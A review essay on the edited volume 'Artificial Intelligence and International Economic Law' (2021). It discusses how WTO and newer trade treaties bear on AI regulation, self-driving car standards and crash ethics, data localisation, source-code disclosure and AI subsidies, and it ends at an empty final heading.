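# Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law (2021), edited by Shin-yi Peng, Ching-Fu Lin and Thomas Streinz

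## How the book was made and how it frames AI

*Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law* (2021) is a collection of 17 chapters by 21 authors, most of them legal scholars. Shin-yi Peng, Ching-Fu Lin and Thomas Streinz edited it for Cambridge University Press. The book examines how artificial intelligence (AI) and economic treaties affect each other. AI is changing what countries sell to each other and how they sell it, which strains treaties written for an older economy. Those treaties also bind governments, so a country that wants to regulate AI has to check whether its rules break a promise to its trading partners.

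International economic law is the body of treaties and rulings that govern trade and investment between countries. At its centre is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which since 1995 has administered the main global trade treaties and a system for settling disputes under them. Four of those treaties matter most for the book:

- The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) dates from 1947 and covers trade in goods. Governments used it to bring down tariffs, and it generally forbids them to discriminate against foreign products.
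- The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) came with the founding of the WTO. Each member opens only the service sectors it has listed, and may attach limits even to those, so governments kept more control over services than over goods.
- The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) limits how product rules and standards may restrict trade. In its vocabulary a "technical regulation" is mandatory and a "standard" is voluntary.
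- The agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS Agreement) obliges members to protect patents, copyright and other intellectual property, including trade secrets.

WTO law also has exceptions that let members restrict trade for other aims, such as security or health. Much of the book concerns how far those exceptions extend.

### From a conference to an open-access book

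Most of the authors met in Taipei in autumn 2019 at the sixth biennial conference of the Asian International Economic Law Network, part of the Society of International Economic Law. The conference was about how AI would transform international economic law. National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan organised it, and two of the editors taught there, Peng as Distinguished Professor of Law and Lin as Associate Professor. Peng had also been a commissioner of Taiwan's communications regulator and was on the WTO's list of people who may sit on dispute panels. Streinz was Adjunct Professor at New York University School of Law and Executive Director of its Guarini Global Law & Tech programme. A few contributors worked outside universities, including Aik Hoe Lim, a director at the WTO, and Dan Ciuriak, who ran a consultancy in Ottawa.

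The two scholarly networks behind the conference supported the project, as did Taiwan's Ministry of Science and Technology, a research centre at National Tsing Hua University and a Jean Monnet academic network on trade and investment in services. Erasmus+, the European Union's education programme, co-funded the Jean Monnet network, and Peng and colleagues credit Erasmus+ money with making the book free to read online. The chapters appeared online on 1 October 2021, and a paperback followed in 2024. The Creative Commons BY-NC-ND 4.0 licence lets anyone copy and share the text for non-commercial purposes with credit, but distributing an altered version requires permission. On Cambridge's website, chapters 2, 3 and 4 have each appeared with the previous chapter's summary, so Gregory Shaffer's argument appears under Rolf H. Weber's title.

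The book has five parts after the editors' introduction. The first, on shifts in the global economic order, has chapters by Shaffer, by Weber, and by Ciuriak and Vlada Rodionova. The second part is on WTO law. Lim and Peng write about product standards, Bryan Mercurio and Ronald Yu about intellectual property, and Yuka Fukunaga about disputes. The third part, on data, has chapters by Streinz, by Alan Hervé, and by Frederike Zufall and Raphael Zingg. The fourth, on the limits trade law sets on AI regulation, has chapters by Lin, by Neha Mishra, and by Kelly K. Shang and Rachel R. Du. The fifth, on where the trading system may go, has chapters by Henry Gao, by Jane K. Winn and Yi-Shyuan Chiang, and by Lisa Toohey.

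### Disruption

In their opening chapter, Peng, Lin and Streinz divide AI into humans, machines, algorithms and data, and ask how the law affects each. They do not settle on a definition of AI because, they argue, a specific one would miss much of the technology and an expansive one would be of little practical use to a lawyer. They organise the chapter around the themes of disruption, regulation and reconfiguration.

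AI disruption has technological, economic and legal sides. The technology is less new than the word "disruption" implies. Its founding ideas date from the 1950s but succeeded only after 2000, when large datasets and enough computing power became available. Progress was then sometimes sudden. In 2004, the best entrant in a desert race for driverless cars held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, got stuck after less than eight miles. A year later, five cars finished a 132-mile course.

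On the economic side, the editors stress that AI produces new information from existing data, which makes data a resource that firms and states compete for. They also expect what crosses borders to change, as robots and 3D printing make it easier to manufacture goods at home and online delivery makes it easier to buy services from abroad.

This raises legal questions, and the editors' first example is the line between goods and services. A connected appliance whose maker keeps improving its software is partly a good and partly a service. Since GATT and GATS impose different obligations, the classification can decide whether a government has to admit the product at all, and Peng and colleagues warn that the results may be arbitrary. A related question under GATS is whether a country's decades-old promise to open a sector in which people did the work covers an AI system that now does it.

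Their second example is an AI system whose owner named it as an inventor, a case Mercurio and Yu (2021) discuss in detail in *Convergence, Complexity and Uncertainty*. Stephen Thaler, the head of Imagination Engines, applied for patents on a food container and a warning light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Between December 2019 and April 2020, the British, European and American patent offices rejected the applications because they read their laws as requiring a human inventor.

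The refusals do not resolve the harder problem of applying patent requirements to AI. Under the TRIPS Agreement, an invention must be new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use. Examiners judge the inventive step by asking whether the invention would be obvious to an imaginary expert who has read everything in the field but has no creativity. If AI takes over that expert's role, at the extreme every invention looks obvious. Patent applicants must also disclose enough for others to reproduce the invention, and nobody has settled how much of an algorithm or its training data that would include. Copyright is not a substitute for a patent because it protects the expression of a program but not the underlying method. Mercurio and Yu expect developers to rely on trade secrets instead, which would defeat one purpose of the patent system, the spread of technical knowledge. They propose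 no new rule for TRIPS, but advise developers to settle ownership and risk by contract.

The last example comes from investment law, which traditionally deals with businesses that commit resources to a host country over the long term. A digital firm can serve a country's whole population without opening an office there, so it may have no "investment" of the usual kind. The editors don't develop this point. They say the book focuses primarily on trade, and no chapter has investment in its title.

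### Regulation

The editors sort AI regulation by purpose into economic, social and administrative regulation. Economic regulation aims to promote innovation and efficient markets through technical standards, competition law or intellectual property. Social regulation guards against harms such as discrimination or the loss of privacy. Administrative regulation secures accountability through requirements such as transparency or human control. The editors acknowledge that economic and social rules overlap. The difference still matters in a dispute, because a government defending a social rule will often have to rely on the treaties' exceptions. The editors leave open whether those exceptions are too wide or too narrow for AI.

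Sorting AI by component means asking how the law treats hardware, algorithms and data. The United States had already restricted exports of specialised AI chips to China, and newer trade agreements bar governments from forcing companies to reveal their source code. The editors concentrate on data, reasoning that machine learning depends on it and that a law about data is therefore also a law about AI. This is probably their most consequential choice, because it gives the book a subject on which trade law already has a good deal to offer and leaves the trade in chips without a chapter of its own.

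WTO treaties bind states, but companies, technical bodies and mixed groups of experts wrote many of the early principles for AI. Some non-governmental organisations left such groups because they feared that corporations had captured the process. Governments, with the European Union first among them, were meanwhile moving from voluntary ethical principles towards ordinary legislation. The WTO is used to dealing with rules made by governments, but the editors think the conceptual problems would remain even after this shift.

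### Reconfiguration

The editors use "reconfiguration" to mean change in trade law itself, which they see coming from several sources, including new treaties outside the WTO. Their favourite example is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020. It covers familiar matters such as data flows and electronic signatures, but also frameworks for AI ethics and governance. Its rules are divided into modules, and other countries can either join the agreement or copy a single module into another treaty or into domestic policy. WTO members, by contrast, have negotiated on the principle that everyone accepts the whole package.

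Peng and colleagues find little comparable activity at the WTO apart from talks on electronic commerce among some members. They doubt the organisation is the best forum for governing AI, and argue only that its existing network of agreements and officials is too useful to ignore. They also expect the rivalry between the United States and China to shape whatever emerges. Winn and Chiang's chapter is about that rivalry, which they describe as a "land rush" for control over global knowledge infrastructures.

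Old treaties can also change without new text, when members argue over them in committees or litigate. Fukunaga, in *Are Digital Trade Disputes "Trade Disputes"?*, doubts that the present WTO procedure can handle digital disputes. Only governments can bring WTO cases, but a digital dispute may set a company against its own government, or consumers against a large internet company over privacy. Digital disputes also involve a different balance between trade and other values. Fukunaga therefore wants a future WTO agreement on electronic commerce to have special dispute rules that let companies and consumers take part.

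More speculatively, AI could be used within trade law itself. Customs offices already automate paperwork. The editors suggest that computer code might one day supplement or replace some conventional rules, especially where transactions are too many or too complex for people to follow. They would rather have tools that extend what lawyers can do than robots that replace lawyers. In the final chapter, Toohey considers how such technology could change the way the WTO works and produce better outcomes than the present system.

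### How ambitious should trade law be?

The contributors disagree, most sharply in the first part of the book, about how much of this to attempt through trade law. According to *Trading Artificial Intelligence* (Ciuriak and Rodionova, 2021), AI had mostly not run into trade barriers. Industrial AI usually passed between sophisticated companies, inside machines that regulators already knew how to check. Even in medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved some 64 devices and algorithms based on AI or machine learning since 2012.

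Ciuriak and Rodionova do not expect this to last. They expect national AI rules to act as non-tariff measures, which are conditions other than customs duties that a foreign product must meet to enter a market. For example, regulators designed medical device approval for products that always give the same answer to the same input, so a system that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit. Beyond such technical matters, they foresee friction over AI's effects on society, national security and jobs. They predict that lawyers, doctors and other professionals will defend their incomes much as medieval guilds did, with licensing rules that keep AI out.

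WTO law gives governments some room to take precautions. A member may set stricter requirements than the international standard as long as they are not arbitrary or discriminatory, and under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health it may act provisionally while the science is incomplete. But members have had long, bitter disputes over what counts as genuine precaution in food. *Trading AI*, a 2020 draft, predicted in its abstract that AI would be even more difficult because it affects a much broader range of interests.

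Shaffer concludes from similar worries that trade negotiators should hold back. Shaffer (2021), in *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy*, a chapter that began as a keynote speech at the Taipei conference, lists eight risks of an economy built on data and AI:

- inequality and winner-takes-all companies
- social control through surveillance
- damage to democracy
- threats to national security
- the failure of systems on which everyone depends
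- the loss of manufacturing in developing countries before they have grown rich
- conflict between the great powers
- the loss of privacy and dignity

Governments sign trade agreements partly to bind themselves, so that they cannot give in when a domestic industry asks for protection. Shaffer's central argument is that this makes sense for tariffs but little sense for rules on privacy or security, where voters may reasonably want something different after the next election and "each country should be free to change its mind."

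Shaffer also argues that variety among countries' systems makes the world economy more resilient. In the 2008 financial crisis, China's banks were less exposed to the American housing market than others were, so China could keep buying and the world economy recovered faster. If every country had run the same system, all of them would have crashed together. Shaffer wants the same variety in digital regulation because so little is known about what works.

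He would accept a limited agreement. It would cover electronic signatures, fraud and spam, require equal treatment of foreign digital products with some exceptions, and give poorer countries technical help before the obligations apply to them. Cybersecurity and social policy would stay mainly national, and he expects countries to keep diverging on privacy and competition. Regulators would report to and question one another. He would also widen GATT's security exception, which is worded for war and emergencies and fits routine cyber defence badly.

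In *Global Law in the Face of Datafication and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Weber argues that law exists to stabilise expectations, and that divergent national rules cannot do this for a global network. He calls for an international framework based on transparency, accountability, and safety and robustness. It should also counter abuse by dominant firms, unequal access to networks, and unjustified requirements to keep data inside a country. WTO law would need new provisions on data flows and would have to include private standards and industry best practices, which it now mostly leaves out. He says all this requires "setting traditional sovereignty considerations aside."

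Weber and Shaffer disagree less than those slogans suggest. Weber's goal is "legal interoperability", somewhere between full harmonisation and fragmentation, and he warns that too much interoperability would override social and cultural differences. Shaffer wants common standards wherever countries can easily agree on them. But when countries differ, Weber tends to see a restriction on data as digital protectionism that needs a justification, whereas Shaffer sees it as a policy choice that trade law should normally leave alone.

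Shaffer develops his case better than Weber does, because he explains who would decide and why voters should be able to reverse the decision. Weber concedes that governments have become less willing to accept new international rules, but does not explain what would change their minds. Shaffer acknowledges that his own scheme also has a weakness, since regulators learn little from one another when powerful domestic interests benefit from their ignorance.

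## Self-driving cars: whose standards and whose ethics

The self-driving car is the book's most detailed example of how AI regulation can conflict with trade law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that manufacturers fear other countries will shut out a vehicle they developed for one market. Peng (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Standards under the Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement*, and Lim (2021), in *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0*, examine which trade rules apply to technical standards for such products. Lin (2021), in *Public Morals, Trade Secrets, and the Dilemma of Regulating Automated Driving Systems*, asks whether a country may also require the cars to follow its own moral standards.

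Peng and Lin both use the scale of SAE International, an engineering association, which ranks cars by how much of the driving the system does:

- Level 0: a human does all the driving.
- Level 1: the system controls either the steering or the speed.
- Level 2: the system controls both, but the human keeps watching the road.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving, but the human must take over when necessary.
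- Level 4: the system needs no human within a defined area.
- Level 5: the system can drive anywhere, in all conditions.

Lin reserves the term "automated driving system" for levels 3 to 5 of driving automation. Lawmakers have used "autonomous" to mean anything from level 5 alone to the whole scale, which makes regulation unclear and confuses buyers.

When Peng wrote, major carmakers were promising level 5 by 2021. Ford planned a more modest level 4 ride-sharing car for that year, which would stay inside a mapped area, and the industry has ended up closer to Ford's plan. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's now carry passengers in a growing number of cities, but only within set service areas. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that early predictions of widespread automated driving did not come true. In Europe the law has also kept numbers down. According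 to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the EU has allowed driverless vehicles onto the market since 2022, but only up to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift that limit, first for cars that park themselves.

### A good or a service?

Peng's main example is Technical Reference 68, which Singapore's standards council issued in 2019. Its cybersecurity rules require developers to submit documents for a security review, assess the risk of attack and follow security principles from the car's design to its retirement. Peng imagines China complaining to the WTO that these rules keep Chinese cars out of Singapore. A panel would first have to decide whether the rules concern a good, a service or both.

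Carmakers now update a car's software throughout its life, and many expect to earn more from rides as car sales decline. Self-driving cars also depend on constant communication with other vehicles, roadside equipment and remote servers. Hackers who breached that infrastructure could in principle take control of a whole fleet. Peng concludes that safety rules should cover the entire system, since separate standards for parts such as steering wheels no longer make sense.

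Peng then classifies cars by their level of automation, treating a privately owned level 0 car as a good, a shared level 5 car as a service, and levels 1 to 4 as both. The classification matters because the TBT Agreement, which covers goods, has much stronger rules on standards than GATS, which covers services. Under the TBT Agreement, governments must notify other members of draft regulations, use relevant international standards as a basis and avoid restricting trade more than necessary. GATS has a few general requirements, such as that standards be reasonable and no more burdensome than necessary, which Peng thinks are too limited for level 5. If she is right, governments will face weaker trade rules as cars become more automated.

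But her scheme ties automation to ownership, and the two don't have to go together. An ordinary taxi is a level 0 car that provides a service, while a family could own a level 5 car. It is also hard to see why cruise control, at level 1, would turn a car into a partial service. And a WTO tribunal classifies the government's measure, not the car. As Peng acknowledges, the WTO's Appellate Body decides case by case whether a measure falls under GATT, GATS or both.

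Lim suggests that the TBT Agreement will probably keep applying, because it covers mandatory rules about product characteristics, which arguably include a product's sensors and source code. Governments seem to agree, because they have notified the WTO's TBT committee of more and more draft rules on autonomous vehicles, mostly about safety and performance.

### Standards that no government wrote

Even for goods, the TBT Agreement's strictest rules apply to technical regulations, which are mandatory, but Peng found that most countries preferred voluntary standards for self-driving cars. The United States issued non-binding guidance, and Britain had a voluntary code of practice for testing. In 2019, eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Baidu, published their own framework for safe automated driving. Governments lacked the expertise to write detailed rules, and the technology was changing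 faster than they could legislate.

This creates a problem for a country that wants to complain, because WTO disputes are about measures attributable to a government. Private conduct can qualify if the government is sufficiently involved, but it is unclear from past rulings exactly how much involvement is enough.

The complainant may also want to show that the standard is mandatory in practice, so that the stricter rules apply. In a dispute over American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, a WTO panel reasoned that a voluntary measure could become mandatory through the combined effect of other government actions. Peng suggests that courts could have this effect on car standards. After a crash, a judge has to decide whether the car's design was defective, and it is convenient to compare the design with an industry standard, so a manufacturer that ignored the standard would take a serious legal risk.

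Lim thinks the distinction between voluntary and mandatory standards matters less than people suppose. Article 4 and Annex 3 of the TBT Agreement contain a code of good practice for voluntary standards, whose rules on discrimination, unnecessary restrictions and international standards largely mirror those for mandatory technical regulations. Governments must ensure that their central standards bodies follow the code, and must take whatever "reasonable measures" they can to make local and non-governmental bodies follow it too. If the results are unsatisfactory, another member can bring a dispute.

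It is hard to know what counts as a "non-governmental body." The treaty defines it as any body that is not part of central or local government, and specifically includes those with legal power to enforce a technical regulation. Lim leaves open how the definition applies to bodies without that power. Peng agrees that this is the key issue, but replies that government involvement and binding force are partly intertwined. For example, if a ministry commissions an industry standard and the courts then rely on it, the standard becomes more official and harder to refuse.

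Her chapter does not say where to draw the line. If use in court were enough, almost any respected industry standard could become a technical regulation, and governments would be responsible for documents they did not help write. Lim's approach avoids this and works well for established standards organisations. It is less helpful for something like the eleven companies' framework, because it is unclear whether a group of companies is a standards body or what a government could reasonably make it do.

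Since then, governments have written more of the rules themselves. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after sale. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to accommodate automated cars, including those without traditional driver controls, a change close to what Peng wanted.

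The new rules come in two versions, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement. China and the United States are parties to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China led the drafting of the Global Technical Regulation's core contents and is preparing mandatory national standards for levels 3 and 4.

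Mandatory rules remove much of the doubt about whether the TBT Agreement applies, but industry still has a large say in what counts as safe. The UN rules rely on a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer makes that argument and will probably cite industry standards to support it.

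### A car that ranks pedestrians

Lin's chapter begins with the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Lin argues that self-driving cars make this a practical problem, because programmers have to decide in advance how a car will respond to an unavoidable crash.

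At the time, the only government initiative he found on the question was a 2017 report by a German ethics commission. One of its twenty non-binding rules prohibited any distinction between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Another said that a choice between one human life and another could not be standardised or programmed in an ethically unquestionable way.

Lin expects other countries to reach different answers. His main evidence is the Moral Machine, an online survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed people imaginary crashes and asked whom the car should spare. It collected about 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. Lin says respondents in China, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and other East Asian countries preferred to save the elderly over the young, while those in North America and Europe preferred to save the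 young.

This overstates the result. The original 2018 paper, *The Moral Machine Experiment* by Edmond Awad and colleagues, found that a group of "Eastern" countries had a much weaker preference for saving the young, not a preference for saving the old. The preference for saving people of high status was also weaker there, so the survey poorly supports the hypothetical case that Lin builds on it.

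In that case, China admits only cars whose crash algorithms take account of pedestrians' social status or even their social credit scores. To check compliance, it requires manufacturers to hand over their source code and training data. Lin examines these requirements under WTO law, one treaty at a time.

GATT forbids a member to treat imports worse than "like" domestic products, or to favour one member's products over another's. Products are "like" if they compete closely enough. If buyers see cars with and without the ranking algorithm as substitutes, a rule that burdens foreign manufacturers more could be discriminatory even though it applies to every car. The regulator's moral reasons matter at this stage only if they affect how the products compete. A rule about training data raises a further problem because it governs how a company makes the car. WTO members have long disagreed about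 whether they may regulate foreign production methods.

China could then rely on GATT Article XX(a), the exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals." A tribunal would weigh the importance of China's aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, and ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. China would also have to show that it was not applying the measure arbitrarily or as disguised protection. Past rulings let each member define public morals according to its own values, and Lin concludes that governments have "ample leeway" to define their morals and to act on them.

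The first half of that conclusion is sounder than the second. Lin cites disputes over American restrictions on online gambling, Chinese controls on foreign publications and films, the EU's ban on seal products, and a Colombian tariff meant to combat money laundering. The tribunals accepted or assumed that each government had a moral aim, but all four governments lost. China and Colombia could not show that their measures were necessary, and the United States and the EU could not show that theirs were applied even-handedly. So China could probably persuade a tribunal that social credit is a matter of public morals in China, but it would find the import rule much harder to justify.

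The TBT Agreement applies as well. Lin says that it has no public morals exception but also lists its Article 2.2 among clauses similar to Article XX(a), which is confusing. Article 2.2 is an obligation, not an exception. It says that a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if the objective is not met. Its list of objectives is open-ended, so public morals could qualify though it does not mention them. One difference is the burden of proof. China would have to justify a measure that already broke GATT under Article XX(a), whereas under Article 2.2 the complainant would have to show that a less restrictive rule would achieve the objective.

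Meeting Article 2.2 would not excuse a breach of Article 2.1, which prohibits discrimination. But tribunals have read Article 2.1 to allow unequal effects that "stem exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction." China could therefore make its moral argument there too, which makes the missing exception less important.

Article 2.4 requires members to base their regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective. Lin thought global agreement on crash ethics was implausible, and it still is. The UN requirements that UN News describes concern safety, testing and record-keeping, so a government with a moral objective could argue that they do not address that objective.

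The EU has since adopted the reverse of Lin's hypothetical law. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), when a risk to human life is unavoidable, a fully automated vehicle must not give people different weight because of their personal characteristics or put its passengers' lives ahead of those of people outside. The ban resembles the German commission's rule, but it is binding. A car that complied with Lin's imagined Chinese law would be illegal in the EU, so a manufacturer selling in both markets would have to write different software for each.

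### Can a regulator check what the car will do?

Manufacturers usually keep source code and training data as trade secrets. Article 39 of TRIPS requires governments to protect information that is secret, commercially valuable and under its owner's control from disclosure or use "contrary to honest commercial practices." The article does not specify whether a government may order disclosure for regulatory purposes, and Lin found no case law on the question. Other TRIPS provisions allow measures in the public interest that do not unreasonably restrain trade.

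Lin therefore suggests limited disclosure. Only the companies that program the ethical decisions would have to show their essential code and data to an expert committee for certification. The law would forbid government agencies to pass the information on. This matters because foreign companies have accused China of forcing them to reveal technology that then reached domestic competitors. Lin's proposal seems sensible, since Article 39 is about unfair competition and a committee that keeps the secrets does not help anyone compete. However, some newer trade agreements directly restrict demands for source code.

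But the committee may not learn what it needs to know from disclosure. Lin distinguishes a "legal black box", which is closed because the law protects its contents, from a "technical black box", which nobody can explain even with full access. Deep learning produces the second kind, because programmers can see every number in the network but cannot say in human terms why it made a decision. If nobody can tell from the code whether a car follows the ethical rule, forcing companies to disclose it contributes little to public morals, and China will struggle to argue that disclosure is necessary.

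This argument works better against the demand for code than against the ethical rule itself, and Lin does not clearly separate the two. Lin also underestimates how useful disclosure would be. A car's cameras cannot see a social credit score, so the car would have to identify the pedestrian and get the score from a database. An inspector could find that connection without understanding the rest of the neural network. The article Lin quotes on the difficulty of interpreting neural networks is from 2004. Researchers can now identify some of what happens inside a network, although they still cannot fully explain how a large one reaches its decisions.

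A regulator could also test the car's behaviour by simulating the same crash thousands of times, changing only the pedestrian's score, and seeing whether the car changes course. This would reveal much less of the manufacturer's technology, so a complainant could argue under the necessity test that it is a less restrictive alternative. Lin says finding such an alternative may be as problematic as defending disclosure, but does not consider behavioural testing in any detail.

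Testing can prove that a car breaks a rule, but not that it will obey the rule in every situation. Fatal dilemmas are also too rare for regulators to learn much about them from road trials. Software could also behave differently when it detects a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. A regulator might therefore reasonably want some access to the design as well.

Regulators have so far combined testing with documents from the manufacturer. For approval in the EU, the European Commission asks for test results, a description of the system and an outline of the software architecture, such as a block diagram. Its list of required information does not include the source code. The UN drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a March 2026 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. China's own standard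 was awaiting approval in June 2026. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang Xuemei, 2026) describes its main elements as safety baselines for each level of automation, user training and standardised test scenarios.

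## Data for AI: who may keep it, move it or demand it

A regulator may want to inspect a carmaker's training data. Governments also want data so that their own companies can build AI, but a few American and Chinese companies already hold much of it. Streinz's chapter, *International Economic Law's Regulation of Data as a Resource* (2021), examines what governments can do about this and how far economic treaties limit them.

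### Three ways to get data to local companies

The mildest policy is for a government to publish its own data. Singapore does this under its "Smart Nation" initiative, and the EU and several developing countries have similar programmes. Open data can help AI: researchers link much of the progress in image recognition to ImageNet, a free collection of pictures. But anyone can download open data, and Streinz suspects that the companies that gain most are those that can combine it with private data they already hold. Chinese companies can also collect open data abroad while facing little foreign competition for data at home. Traffic records from Taipei might be most useful to a company in Taipei, but nobody has shown how often local data is most useful to local companies.

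A second policy is to stop data from leaving the country. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits transfers of personal data to protect privacy, although American critics call it protectionist. India's draft e-commerce policy of 2019 was openly economic, arguing that Indian companies had almost no chance of creating valuable digital products without access to the data that India generates. Streinz thinks the plan raises a neglected question about who captures the value of data, but he does not endorse it and wonders whether India would do better to attract useful data from abroad.

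India had still not adopted the draft when it passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The act lets companies send personal data to any country the government has not restricted, a very different approach from treating data as a national resource.

The third policy is mandatory data sharing, which legally requires companies that hold data to give others access to it. EU payment services rules require banks to pass a customer's account data to other financial companies if the customer consents. Australia's Consumer Data Right lets consumers in certain sectors obtain data about their consumption and send it to accredited companies. Both laws are meant to help new companies compete, but Streinz points out that a government could also use such laws simply to redistribute data.

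The EU has since gone much further with its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and covers connected products such as cars and farm machinery. Users can obtain the data their product generates and have it sent to another company. The largest online platforms may not receive data this way, and recipients may not use it to build a competing product. But data moves only when a user asks, so the act is a slow way to assemble the large datasets that AI training needs.

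### Mobility and control

Streinz separates the treaty rules on data mobility (where data is and where it can go) from those on data control (who has it and who decides how to use it). Newer trade agreements protect mobility, while intellectual property and investment law protect control. A company with a lot of data benefits from both, because it can move the data out of a country and resist orders to share it.

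The older WTO rules on moving data are patchy. Under GATS, a member that has fully opened a service sector may not impose a limit on data transfers that amounts to a total ban on the service. Lesser limits are easier to defend if they treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike. India opened so few sectors that GATS would probably not have stopped its plan.

Two newer agreements go further. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) began with 11 countries around the Pacific, and the USMCA covers the United States, Mexico and Canada. Both forbid governments to restrict business transfers of information across borders, unless the restriction is necessary for a legitimate public policy and does not discriminate arbitrarily. Both also prohibit data localisation rules that require companies to use computing facilities inside a country to do business there.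 The CPTPP lets a government justify localisation on public policy grounds, but the USMCA dropped that option.

The difference matters for data that a company uses only to train a model. To adapt one of Streinz's examples, suppose a foreign company collects loan records and wants to send them home to train a credit-scoring system. Newer agreements protect "digital products" from discrimination, but the records are apparently not a digital product because the company did not produce them for sale. GATS may protect credit scoring as a service, but on Streinz's reading it covers data only when the customer is buying the data. So the government could apparently require the records to stay in the country without breaking either set of rules. The CPTPP and USMCA close this gap because they cover "information" generally.

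The gap may be narrower than Streinz suggests. GATS applies to any measure "affecting trade in services", and a foreign company's credit-scoring system may be worse if the company cannot pool its data. Mishra's chapter, *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), therefore argues that limits on data processing could amount to discrimination against foreign suppliers.

TRIPS protects trade secrets, and newer agreements add protection for source code. The CPTPP bars governments from demanding access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of its sale. The USMCA extends this protection to algorithms, but lets a regulator demand the code for a specific investigation or examination. That exception would cover an inquiry after a crash more clearly than the routine certification of ethical software that Lin proposes for cars.

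Streinz thinks investment law could protect companies' control over data even more strongly. Many investment treaties let a foreign company sue a government before an arbitration tribunal. A company ordered to share its data could argue that the data is an asset and therefore an "investment", and that the order is an expropriation or unfair treatment. If the tribunal agreed, the company would have something like a property right in the data, even if it had none under the country's own law. Streinz expects developing countries to be the most likely targets, because a failed challenge to Australia's tobacco rules may have made investors more careful about suing rich countries.

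He concludes that international economic law favours those who have data over those who need it, and limits what governments can do about the imbalance. He advises countries not to promise free data flows before they know which policies they will want. They might instead let multinational companies move data freely if those companies accept regulation. He also suggests a moratorium on investment claims against certain digital policies.

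His case is strongest on mobility, where he can cite treaty text. His argument about investment law is a prediction, and he acknowledges that tribunals have not settled whether collecting data contributes to the host country's economy or how closely the data must be connected to its territory. A bank that keeps its own copy of the data, and shares it only with the customer's consent, would also have trouble showing expropriation. The treaties did not stop the EU or Australia from passing data-sharing laws.

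Streinz's survey suggests that treaties may not be the main obstacle. Open data can help the strongest companies most, and keeping data at home does not give local companies the skills or computing power to use it. Mishra adds that localisation can leave all of a country's data centres in the hands of a few companies, possibly controlled by the state, which would replace one concentration of power with another.

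### Privacy, portability, ethics and subsidies

Hervé's chapter explains how the EU tries to protect the GDPR from trade law. In 2018 the European Commission published model clauses that support data flows and ban localisation, but let each party adopt whatever privacy safeguards it "deems appropriate". This wording resembles a national security exception and avoids the necessity test found in American-style agreements. Hervé doubts that the EU can persuade many partners to accept the clauses. He thinks the EU has more influence when it decides for itself which countries protect personal data well enough to receive it from the EU. Japan, for example, reformed its law to qualify.

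Zufall and Zingg examine data portability, a user's right to take data from one company to another. They distinguish raw data, which a company receives or observes, from generated data, which it calculates or infers. The GDPR's right to portability covers only raw personal data, and EU rules on moving non-personal data were voluntary when they wrote. They suggest that control of generated data should depend on who paid for the analysis. A free social network could keep its inferences to compensate for its costs, but a customer who paid money for the service should be able to take the results elsewhere. The principle is sensible, but it rests partly on their assumption that generated data grows exponentially in value with scale. The Data Act instead generally leaves inferred data with the company that produced it.

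Mishra asks whether governments can defend data ethics rules under the GATS exceptions for privacy, public morals and public order. She expects most ethical aims to qualify, so disputes will depend on whether a rule is necessary. She doubts that severe limits on data flows improve privacy or security, and reports that experts disagree about how much source code reveals about bias. Yet she expects tribunals to accept compulsory disclosure of code, because private certification, the obvious alternative, is expensive for poorer countries and lacks government oversight. These views are hard to reconcile, because if a rule contributes little to its aim, a tribunal should doubt that it is necessary even before comparing it with the alternatives.

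Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, use "data-sharing" differently from Streinz, to mean a government supplying data to its AI companies. They argue that this is probably a subsidy that other WTO members can act against, because the government provides something valuable, such as medical records or identity photographs, on better terms than the market offers. The data is useful mainly to AI companies and may let them undercut foreign competitors. Other members could then impose extra duties on the resulting robots or cars. A government that published the same data for everyone would be safer, because the benefit would be less specific. Such duties apply only to goods, however, so they would not cover the many AI products that reach customers as online services.

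Shang and Du also defend trade sanctions against governments that use AI to violate rights or threaten security. One of their examples is the European Parliament's call to deny China surveillance technology because of events in Hong Kong. They think the situation there was serious enough to count as an "emergency in international relations", which the security exception requires. In December 2022 a WTO panel found that it was not, in a dispute over American labels for goods from Hong Kong. That ruling makes their argument much harder to sustain, although it never took effect because the United States appealed to an Appellate Body that no longer has any members.

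### China and the e-commerce talks

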